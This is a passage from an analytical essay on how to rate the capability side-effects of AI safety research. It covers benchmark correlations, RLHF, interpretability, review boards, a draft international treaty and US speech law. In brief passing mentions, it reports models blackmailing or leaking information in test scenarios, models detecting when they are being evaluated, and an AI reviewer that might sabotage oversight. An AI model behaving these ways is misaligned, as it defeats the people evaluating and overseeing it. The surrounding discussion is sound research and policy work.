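Christiano also thought that T was small. If a tenth of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, he would expect overall progress to be less than 1% faster, which would bring AGI forward by at most about 36 days if it is ten years away. He thought delays of that size did not justify giving up realistic approaches to safety, and he had seen no reasonable calculation that showed otherwise. But he called his figure a rough argument made without looking at particular cases. It is an average, and it could mislead if one safety paper in a thousand has most of the effect. Another participant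 thought that people concerned with safety had produced some unusually valuable ideas, such as learning from human feedback. Christiano replied that where they had sped up the field, they had mostly done so by spending money on larger models sooner, above all GPT-3, and had done it on purpose.

They also disagreed about what counts as a capability. Christiano pointed out that companies hesitate to sell unreliable models, so research that makes models robust or stops them from confidently stating falsehoods makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value and general capability differ, and that safety work which makes products easier to sell has very little effect on when AGI arrives. But his main example of a harmful externality was the work on InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier model trained with RLHF. He blamed it for bringing ChatGPT forward, which provoked Google and drew billions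 into AI. That is mostly an effect of money and competition, so the example is in tension with his claim that commercial effects are small.

They were closer on whether to build more capable models just to study their safety problems sooner. Christiano had some sympathy for a rule against this. Such a project aims at capability, so its externality is larger, and researchers can usually wait until somebody else has built the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika give similar advice.

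### Testing whether a safety benchmark measures capability

Both rules need a safety score that doesn't simply rise with general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how many common benchmarks meet this condition. The title is the paper's term for misrepresenting capability gains as safety gains.

They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the columns along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum

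w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is a rescaled benchmark result and each w is its weight. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, about zero if unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping the top two gives 80%. They call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

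| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
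| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capabilities, and intuition was a poor guide to which ones did. ANLI, a set of language problems that people wrote to fool earlier models, and tests of resistance to jailbreaks are both supposed to measure robustness against attack, but ANLI had a correlation of 81.5% and jailbreak resistance had a negative one. Models with higher capabilities scores were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS but did worse in the MACHIAVELLI games.

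The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If a model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero and the other term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If both figures are 95%, the other term is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The more accurate model gets a much better (lower) Brier score, though both are perfectly calibrated.

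Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a strong negative correlation with general capabilities, such as WMDP, are not prone to safetywashing, because a developer can't raise the score by training a bigger model. They are right about that, but a correlation of −87.5% is as strong as one of 87.5%, and a developer could raise the score by making the model worse at everything. A safety researcher who uses such a benchmark therefore still has to report how general capabilities changed, to show that she removed dangerous knowledge rather than knowledge in general.

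### What later tests found

With 26 models, chance will often produce a correlation of around 20% between unrelated rankings, and many of these models come from the same few developers. Smaller samples can produce much larger correlations by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. The first seven models seemed to show a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour in other agents and refusing to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

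Wang and colleagues confirmed that the choice of metric matters. R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. When they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71. When they counted only the safe records that a model correctly passed, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested. The benchmark's official score, F1, has a different fault. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

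Other recent results vary with the behaviour tested. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, finds that more capable models are generally safer, probably in part because their developers gave them more safety training. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and finds only a weak link with capability. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour. Ren and colleagues had suspected that tests of knowledge correlate with capability more closely than tests of inclination do. The later results fit that fairly well, but they come from different models and measures of capability.

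### Why a correlation doesn't rate a paper

A correlation between safety and capabilities across models can't show that a particular paper raised capabilities. A company with a large budget can afford both more compute and more safety training, so its models may lead on both even if the safety training does nothing for general capabilities.

The correlation describes how benchmark scores change when developers vary a model's size, data and training all at once, but a safety paper usually changes one thing. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make an existing model repeat fewer misconceptions, and its results on mathematics and reasoning stay the same. Her method's externality is close to zero, even though TruthfulQA has a correlation of 81.2%. Ren and colleagues similarly note that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. Conversely, a paper on jailbreaks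 could contain a trick that makes all training cheaper, and the benchmark's low correlation would not reveal it.

A researcher can measure how much a safety method raises general capabilities by training the same model with and without it, using the same compute, and comparing the two on a broad set of capability benchmarks. She could then convert the difference into a compute-equivalent gain and rate the method like any other. The correlation between safety and capability scores is still useful as a warning. When a paper compares two different models, a higher score on a safety benchmark that tracks capabilities is weak evidence that safety improved.

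Ren and colleagues doubt that convention alone will keep researchers to fair comparisons. In earlier work on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures, some researchers proposed metrics that controlled for general capability, but later papers moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks on which developers can't improve their scores just by scaling up.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

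A controlled comparison of this kind would have helped test Christiano's guess that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the nearest thing to one was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, whose differences Christiano called modest. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, using a second model that predicted human ratings.

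Commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two models, or added other improvements. Both models also learned from human ratings, so what the comparison measures depends on the definition of RLHF. Some people use "RLHF" only for the algorithm behind the later model, while others would also count the method behind the earlier one. Under the narrow definition, the comparison imperfectly measures the externality of RLHF. Under the broad one, it measures only the effect of switching from one kind of RLHF to another, and the externality of learning from human ratings at all could be much larger.

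It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. One commenter thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and had a convenient chat window, and that a model trained by cruder methods would have impressed journalists and investors just as much. Another had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that it was much better. These are impressions, but they show why a rating has to separate a method from the product that uses it. Christiano made the same distinction in his exchange with Hendrycks. He believed Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, so he thought critics should object to the hype around a release and not to the safety research behind it.

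One critic of RLHF argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed the method anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that timing matters even if others would have developed it, and that a harmful side effect has to be compared with the benefits before anyone can call the work harmful. If another group would have developed RLHF a year later, its safety benefits would also have arrived a year later. A researcher who excuses her work's effect on capabilities because others would have done the same work should therefore count less of its safety benefit too, unless the other group would have developed the method less carefully.

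The size of the safety gain is disputed. One commenter argued that RLHF makes models less safe than training them only to imitate text, because it pushes them away from the human writing they learned from. Christiano saw no evidence for this, but he did not treat every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment. Ren and colleagues' results give some support to that caution. The usual tests of whether a model gives the answers people prefer are MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. Scores on these tests had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capabilities, probably because people tend to prefer the answers of more capable models. A higher score on either test is therefore poor evidence that RLHF has made a model safer.

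### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Its mechanistic branch looks for the individual steps a network takes to reach an answer. This knowledge might help people detect a model's hidden aims, but it might also help engineers build better networks. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) concluded that there was no general answer, and that each decision about publishing should depend mainly on how much the work helps alignment compared with capabilities.

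The replies were less cautious on both sides. Supporters of publishing argued that very few people worked on interpretability and very many on capabilities, so open publication would help the small field far more than the large one. One supporter added that even people trying to get better performance out of training find it hard, so researchers who aren't trying will seldom do it by accident.

Another commenter agreed that interpretability had almost no externality at the time, but thought this was only because it didn't yet work. With a very good tool, a researcher could see how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses its moves, and then write the same method as an ordinary program. That understanding would help anyone who wanted to build a stronger system. In this commenter's view, people's ability to align or improve a network grows roughly in proportion to how well they understand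 it. If so, the ratio rule doesn't help choose between interpretability projects, since they all have about the same ratio, and the avoidance rule permits only projects that don't achieve much.

A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne said that many academics who could work on interpretability currently publish papers on capabilities. If they switched, they would probably choose topics that serve both purposes, but the field would still be better off. Such a researcher's counterfactual contribution to AGI could be negative even if her interpretability papers make models slightly better, because she would otherwise have published on capabilities.

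Another writer would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years, a speed-up of about 10%, if everyone could easily look inside their models. Software tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes, so secrecy would badly slow the development of interpretability tools. Few people in this debate have stated so clearly how much acceleration they would accept, though others could reasonably think it far too much.

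There was little evidence in 2023 that interpretability had improved any leading model. Hendrycks said he couldn't name a time when it had. The main counterexample was H3, a language model architecture meant as an alternative to the transformer. Its designers tested it partly on a task based on interpretability research into how transformers repeat earlier patterns. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, safety researchers' worry about H3 was one reason for the post about publishing. The same commenter didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks lose their value as developers scale up, and the exceptions raised in the discussion, such as attention and residual connections, didn't come from interpretability.

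A later essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, goes further and credits close study of the transformer's attention mechanism with many fundamental improvements. Researchers had examined attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information) and unusually large values inside the network. Much of this work was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error, so whether interpretability has a sizeable side effect on capabilities depends partly on whether such work counts as interpretability. The essay says it does, and urges researchers to look for clear methods of using analysis to improve models. Researchers who follow this advice will be trying to advance capabilities, so the argument that they seldom do so by accident will no longer apply to them.

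### Benchmarks and evaluations

A benchmark doesn't itself improve any model, so it has no compute-equivalent gain, but it can still advance capabilities by giving developers a target. Ren and colleagues describe benchmarks as both a source of information about models' abilities and an implicit competition between developers.

GPQA's creators hoped its very difficult science questions would help researchers study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA behaved like any other capability benchmark, and two years later Wang and colleagues used it as half of their measure of capability. Ren and colleagues also examined Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment, while *PropensityBench* uses its ratings, under the newer name LMArena, to measure general capability.

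The correlation with capabilities is more informative about a benchmark than about a method, because it shows how developers can raise their scores. If a benchmark tracks capabilities closely, developers can compete on it by training larger models, and a safety researcher who makes it popular may be encouraging them to do so. Scaling up alone is unlikely to raise scores on a test such as resistance to jailbreaks. Nobody seems to have measured how much effort any safety benchmark has redirected, so a rating in days would be a guess. An assessor could check whether developers began to report the benchmark when launching new models, and whether they presented a higher score as evidence of safety or of intelligence.

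## Rules that would act on a rating

A company or government can respond to a rating with rules that range from asking a few colleagues to read a paper before publication to making the research behind it a crime. The milder rules restrict only what a company releases, so it can still use a discovery it keeps to itself.

### Review boards

Wasil and colleagues, who devised the questionnaire on catastrophic risk, also propose a board to advise a company's leaders on which papers to publish and which models to share. It would have at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. In their example, five volunteers read the abstract of each paper, skim the relevant parts and let most papers through. They read the remaining papers in full and recommend publishing each one, withholding it, or publishing it with some details removed.

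Each company would decide whether the board's recommendations were binding. Wasil and colleagues wanted researchers to consult the board early, especially before a large training run, because changing course might be harder once the work was finished. They didn't expect the board to be overworked. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues thought a board would send only 3 to 10 decisions to full review.

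Board members would have to weigh acceleration against the benefits to safety research and the company's own interests, without a standard way to measure acceleration. A rating could make the first screening of papers more consistent. For example, the board might read in full any paper whose method had a compute-equivalent gain above 1.2, or a gain that grew with scale.

### Responsive release

Wasil and colleagues also propose "responsive release". A team that makes a sensitive discovery writes it up at once but doesn't publish it. Instead, the team time-stamps the paper and stores it, encrypted, in a private repository, with a short statement of why it is withholding the paper. If another group publishes the same finding, or one close enough, the team releases its own paper and can prove that it had the result earlier. If nobody else publishes within a set time, the team may publish anyway.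 Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which let him claim the discovery without revealing it.

Nobody needs to rate a paper once it is in the repository. If a team publishes a result only after somebody else has published it, its paper by design adds almost nothing to what the field would have had anyway.

The scheme would also show how long other groups take to find the same method, which people judging how much a finding shortens timelines usually have to guess. This delay is the time between the stamp and the other group's paper. If a company stored 40 findings and other groups published 30 of them within six months, its staff would have good reason to doubt that their next discovery was years ahead of the field.

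A rule that keeps a discovery secret until another company publishes it, or until a time limit expires, would work less well if every company followed it. Suppose three companies make the same discovery and each stores it in its own repository. Each would wait for another to publish, so all three papers would stay secret until the time limit expired. A trusted third party could compare the repositories, but it would then hold the most valuable secrets in the industry.

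Wasil and colleagues also warn that the team would probably have to share citations with the group that published first, and that somebody has to decide when two findings are similar enough. Useful safety information might also come out late, so they suggest letting researchers appeal for an exemption.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold papers that could help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb, which may have mattered a great deal. Probably the most important of these papers showed that graphite works well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. So a rival can think of the right experiment and still fail to make the discovery. Under responsive release,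 the graphite paper would have stayed in the repository for years.

### What laboratories do

AI companies already withhold research, but apparently without rating it. According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published its capabilities research because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress. This default covers all capabilities research, with no scale for deciding which work to publish as an exception. That year OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, architecture, training method, data or compute, citing competition and safety.

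A Google DeepMind committee met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. In 2023 the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its vetting of papers and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Calling a paper strategic is a judgement about its value to the company, which probably overlaps with its value to other AGI developers but isn't a measure of it.

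A fixed embargo also differs from responsive release because it ends on a set date, whatever rivals have found. If a rival publishes the same method two months into a six-month embargo, the remaining four months do almost nothing to slow the field. If nobody else would have found the method for three years, releasing it after six months gives up most of the possible delay.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company withholds research to slow the field or to protect its lead, because both motives usually lead to the same behavior, except over publicity. A company protecting its lead will hide its methods but advertise what its models can do, while a company trying to slow the field would avoid advertising that too. Cottier thought that publicity about GPT-3's abilities had helped other developers more than anything else.

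### The precedent in the life sciences

Governments have more experience reviewing research in biology, where the same experiment can help people make a vaccine or a weapon. In 2004 the US National Research Council described "experiments of concern", such as those that could make it easier to develop biological weapons. The American Society for Microbiology requires peer reviewers to tell editors about such dangers. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has up to 25 experts in subjects such as microbiology, public health and national defence.

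These reviewers judge how much harm a result could do if misused, not how far it advances biology, so AI companies can learn from their procedures but not their ratings.

The board's best-known case was a paper submitted to *Science* in 2011 that described how to modify the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between mammals. The board recommended removing critical details of the method. Leading researchers then agreed to pause this kind of work for a year while officials reviewed the risks and wrote new safety standards. *Science* eventually published the paper, and the research resumed. Wasil and colleagues fairly credit the board with gaining time, but it didn't keep the work secret.

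As of 2023, the system had large gaps. The board could only advise, and some scientists had said they would have published a paper even if the board had objected. US policy required reviews only for projects funded by certain government agencies. A similar rule for AI would miss most research on frontier models, because companies fund it themselves.

Scientists have sometimes withheld dangerous details without a rule requiring it. When researchers discovered a new strain that produced a highly lethal nerve toxin, they left its genetic sequence out of their paper but shared it with colleagues who could work on an antitoxin. They could do this because most of the danger was in a single detail that few people needed.

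AI papers may be harder to redact. Cottier estimates that OpenAI would have slowed other developers much less by cutting the training settings from its GPT-3 paper than by hiding that such a model worked.

### The proposed international agreement

The strictest proposal would have governments ban some AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its authors, who work at MIRI, want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, by halting progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist. MIRI's dated publication list, *Research*, showed no revised version in early November 2026.

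The agreement bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no approval. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² operations.

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits less effective. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. At 10-fold a year, this would take two years. Scher and colleagues also cite the transformer's gain as an example of a sudden jump in efficiency. Their argument for restricting research therefore rests on compute-equivalent gains, but the restriction doesn't set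 a limit on those gains.

The agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways of spreading training over many sites that would let developers escape monitoring, or training methods designed to evade the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
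- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would class each restricted activity as banned or controlled. Controlled activities could continue under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research. The agreement would permit and encourage work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

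Training runs above 10²² operations can also use only AI techniques on a whitelist, so a new method is forbidden in large runs until officials approve it. The article that creates the whitelist gives no criteria for adding a technique. A rating would help officials identify techniques they could safely approve, such as one that makes models harder to attack but slower and more expensive to train.

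A technical body would maintain both the whitelist and the research categories. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundaries of restricted research as the field changed. In an emergency, the body's director could change these boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. MIRI's *Summary* adds that members would review the whole agreement every three years.

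### Judging by topic

An earlier draft of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used broader categories. The main difference between its *Article VIII* and the November 2025 version is that the earlier one has no size condition.

| Type of research | Earlier draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Only if it significantly raises capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cuts the compute needed |
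| Distributed training | All of it, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Only if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites or evade the compute limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All of it | Only if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Chip design and manufacture | Any advance | Any advance |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt unless they advance general capabilities |

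With the earlier list, an official only has to decide what a paper is about. This is much easier than rating it, because nobody has to estimate a gain or guess when another group would have found the same thing. But the answer is yes or no, as with a tick on the x-risk sheet, so an optimizer that saves 1% of compute and an architecture that saves 90% get the same treatment.

The later version depends on measurement again because it uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically", but it doesn't say how large an improvement has to be. Officials could define a dramatic cut as a gain of 2 or more, tested at several scales. But to apply that definition to a new method, somebody would have to run the experiments that the agreement may forbid.

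"Attention Is All You Need" shows how hard the judgement can be. If both sets of rules had existed in 2017, a reviewer using the later version might have exempted the transformer paper because it was about translation, a specific application. Another might have noticed that the network also did well at parsing and classed it as a better way to train general-purpose AI. They could also have disagreed about whether the saving in compute was dramatic, because the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models. Under the earlier draft, both would probably have restricted the paper, but they would also have restricted almost every other paper on making neural networks more efficient.

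The whitelist would have given officials a second chance to assess the transformer. Its original training run would have been far too small to need approval, but nobody could have used the design in a run above 10²² operations until it was on the list. By the time a developer applied, officials might have had results from models of several sizes showing that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

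Another gap is that the category for training methods doesn't cover a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, since prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yet according to the notes on the article, the ban should extend to improvements in inference (running a finished model). An official could still restrict the paper under the article's general wording about research that advances superintelligence, but this would be hard to predict from the list.

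### Checking compliance

Under the agreement, each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and take reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article IX of the earlier draft also provided for monitoring researchers' whereabouts, but the later version dropped this.

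*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help check or support compliance, but leaves open which research to restrict. The measures include rewards for whistleblowers, automated review of code, and registration of research plans before work begins. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, because the researcher would have had to lie or avoid registering. Scher acknowledges that predicting the later effects of a research plan is inherently difficult, and anyone rating a paper faces the same problem.

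Some of this is feasible because few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical.

Small experiments would be much harder to find. Scher cites research showing that developers needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. The agreement allows clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. Methods that help only at scale would be easier to detect, because testing them requires larger experiments.

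Inspectors could also test new models. If the rules bar developers from using more compute or better methods, an unexpectedly capable model suggests that somebody has broken them. But measured performance is unreliable evidence, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. The people who continued would probably not be typical, because a ban would deter those who respect the law, while a secret government project might keep all its staff.

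### Ratings that attract attention

Developers could use a public register of highly rated papers as a reading list. Even a label on an unpublished project can reveal something, which is why Conjecture protects even its interest in a published technique. A company could avoid most of these risks by publishing only old ratings or yearly totals and keeping the rest confidential.

Governments would find it harder to keep quiet, because enforcement draws attention. Mark and Scher note that US officials often deal with leaks of classified information informally, since a trial may require them to disclose more of it. A government that prosecuted someone for publishing a training method would confirm to other developers that the method was worth trying.

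### Gaming and pressure

Authors who know the rules can write their papers to avoid them. Under the agreement's exemption, a team with a better optimizer has good reason to test it only on medical scans and call the result a medical paper. A reviewer with the code could train a small general-purpose model with and without the optimizer and measure the difference. This test would catch many such papers, but not those whose methods work only at large scale.

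Rules can also encourage the publication they are meant to prevent. Export controls on technical information generally exempt basic research and anything already in the public domain. Wasil and colleagues point out that a company may therefore publish information to escape the controls.

Members of a company's review board have reason to go easy on a paper that excites the company's leaders, because they may fear retaliation if they recommend withholding it. Wasil and colleagues want leaders to visibly support the board, but leaders who do so sincerely are the least likely to retaliate anyway. Outside inspectors depend less on the company's goodwill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests something similar for AI. An inspector would still need employees to explain which methods the company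 already had, because a paper's effect depends on what other developers know.

### Outside scrutiny

Withholding research makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes and study dangers. Safety researchers at universities rely on published methods and models, and a company can't easily tell in advance which of them will notice a flaw. The usual reply is that companies can share sensitive work with a few trusted people. Computer security researchers have long done a version of this, reporting a vulnerability privately and publishing it after someone has fixed it.

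That arrangement can end once the vulnerability is fixed, because it is then much less dangerous. A method that speeds up AI research has no equivalent fix, so there may never be an obvious time to publish it. Private sharing also lets the company choose its own critics. Wasil and colleagues' proposed appeal process would help with individual papers, but only the company's researchers could use it, because outsiders wouldn't know which papers to appeal for.

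### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to block publication, but it doesn't prevent a company from withholding its own papers. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional, so to defend one, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

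A rating might weaken the government's case. Suppose an official testifies that a paper would bring AGI forward by 30 days. That effect is important if AGI is dangerous, but it isn't obviously immediate, and the publisher's lawyers could argue that another group would have published the method within months.

The main case on software concerns an encryption program called Snuffle. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote it, argued that he couldn't publish or teach it freely because export rules required a licence. A district court agreed that the rules restrained his speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit declined to extend this protection to object code, which instructs machines rather than people. Although the case set no binding precedent, Mark and Scher infer from it that courts would probably protect training algorithms but not model weights.

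Cottier advised developers to worry most about publishing algorithmic insights and less about releasing models. If Mark and Scher are right, the government would find it hardest to restrict the outputs that spread progress fastest, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow progress towards AGI.

Strict secrecy laws can last a long time without a clear court ruling, as US nuclear law has. Since 1946, it has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar law for AI would cover far more people, many of whom do ordinary commercial or academic work. Scher warns that governments could misuse such controls for political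 repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### More papers than reviewers

Review boards made sense when a company published a few dozen papers a year. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from one unreleased model, about 40 times the number of publications it listed for 2022. If five board members each spent ten minutes on every abstract, the first screening would take them about 600 hours in total. They could probably dismiss most mathematics papers at a glance, but they couldn't do that with 722 papers on training methods.

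Reviewing a random sample wouldn't help much. If 5 of the 722 papers were important and the board read 20 at random, it would have only a 13% chance of finding at least one of them. It would do better to have the model's developers rank the papers first, although they might rank them to serve their own interests.

Automated reviewers could read everything, and Scher favours using them for registered plans, finished papers and code, but warns that people may trick the reviewing model or that the model may sabotage the process. Language models were poor at predicting reviewers' decisions in tests by Ye and colleagues, and nobody can be confident that newer models would recognise a breakthrough comparable to the transformer.

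A model that does AI research may not write papers. It could devise a better training method, test it and use it in its developer's next model within a week, and a board that reviews publications would never see the method. Scher suggests checking models' inputs and outputs for restricted research as they run. Such work needs few chips, so these checks would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster in the world.
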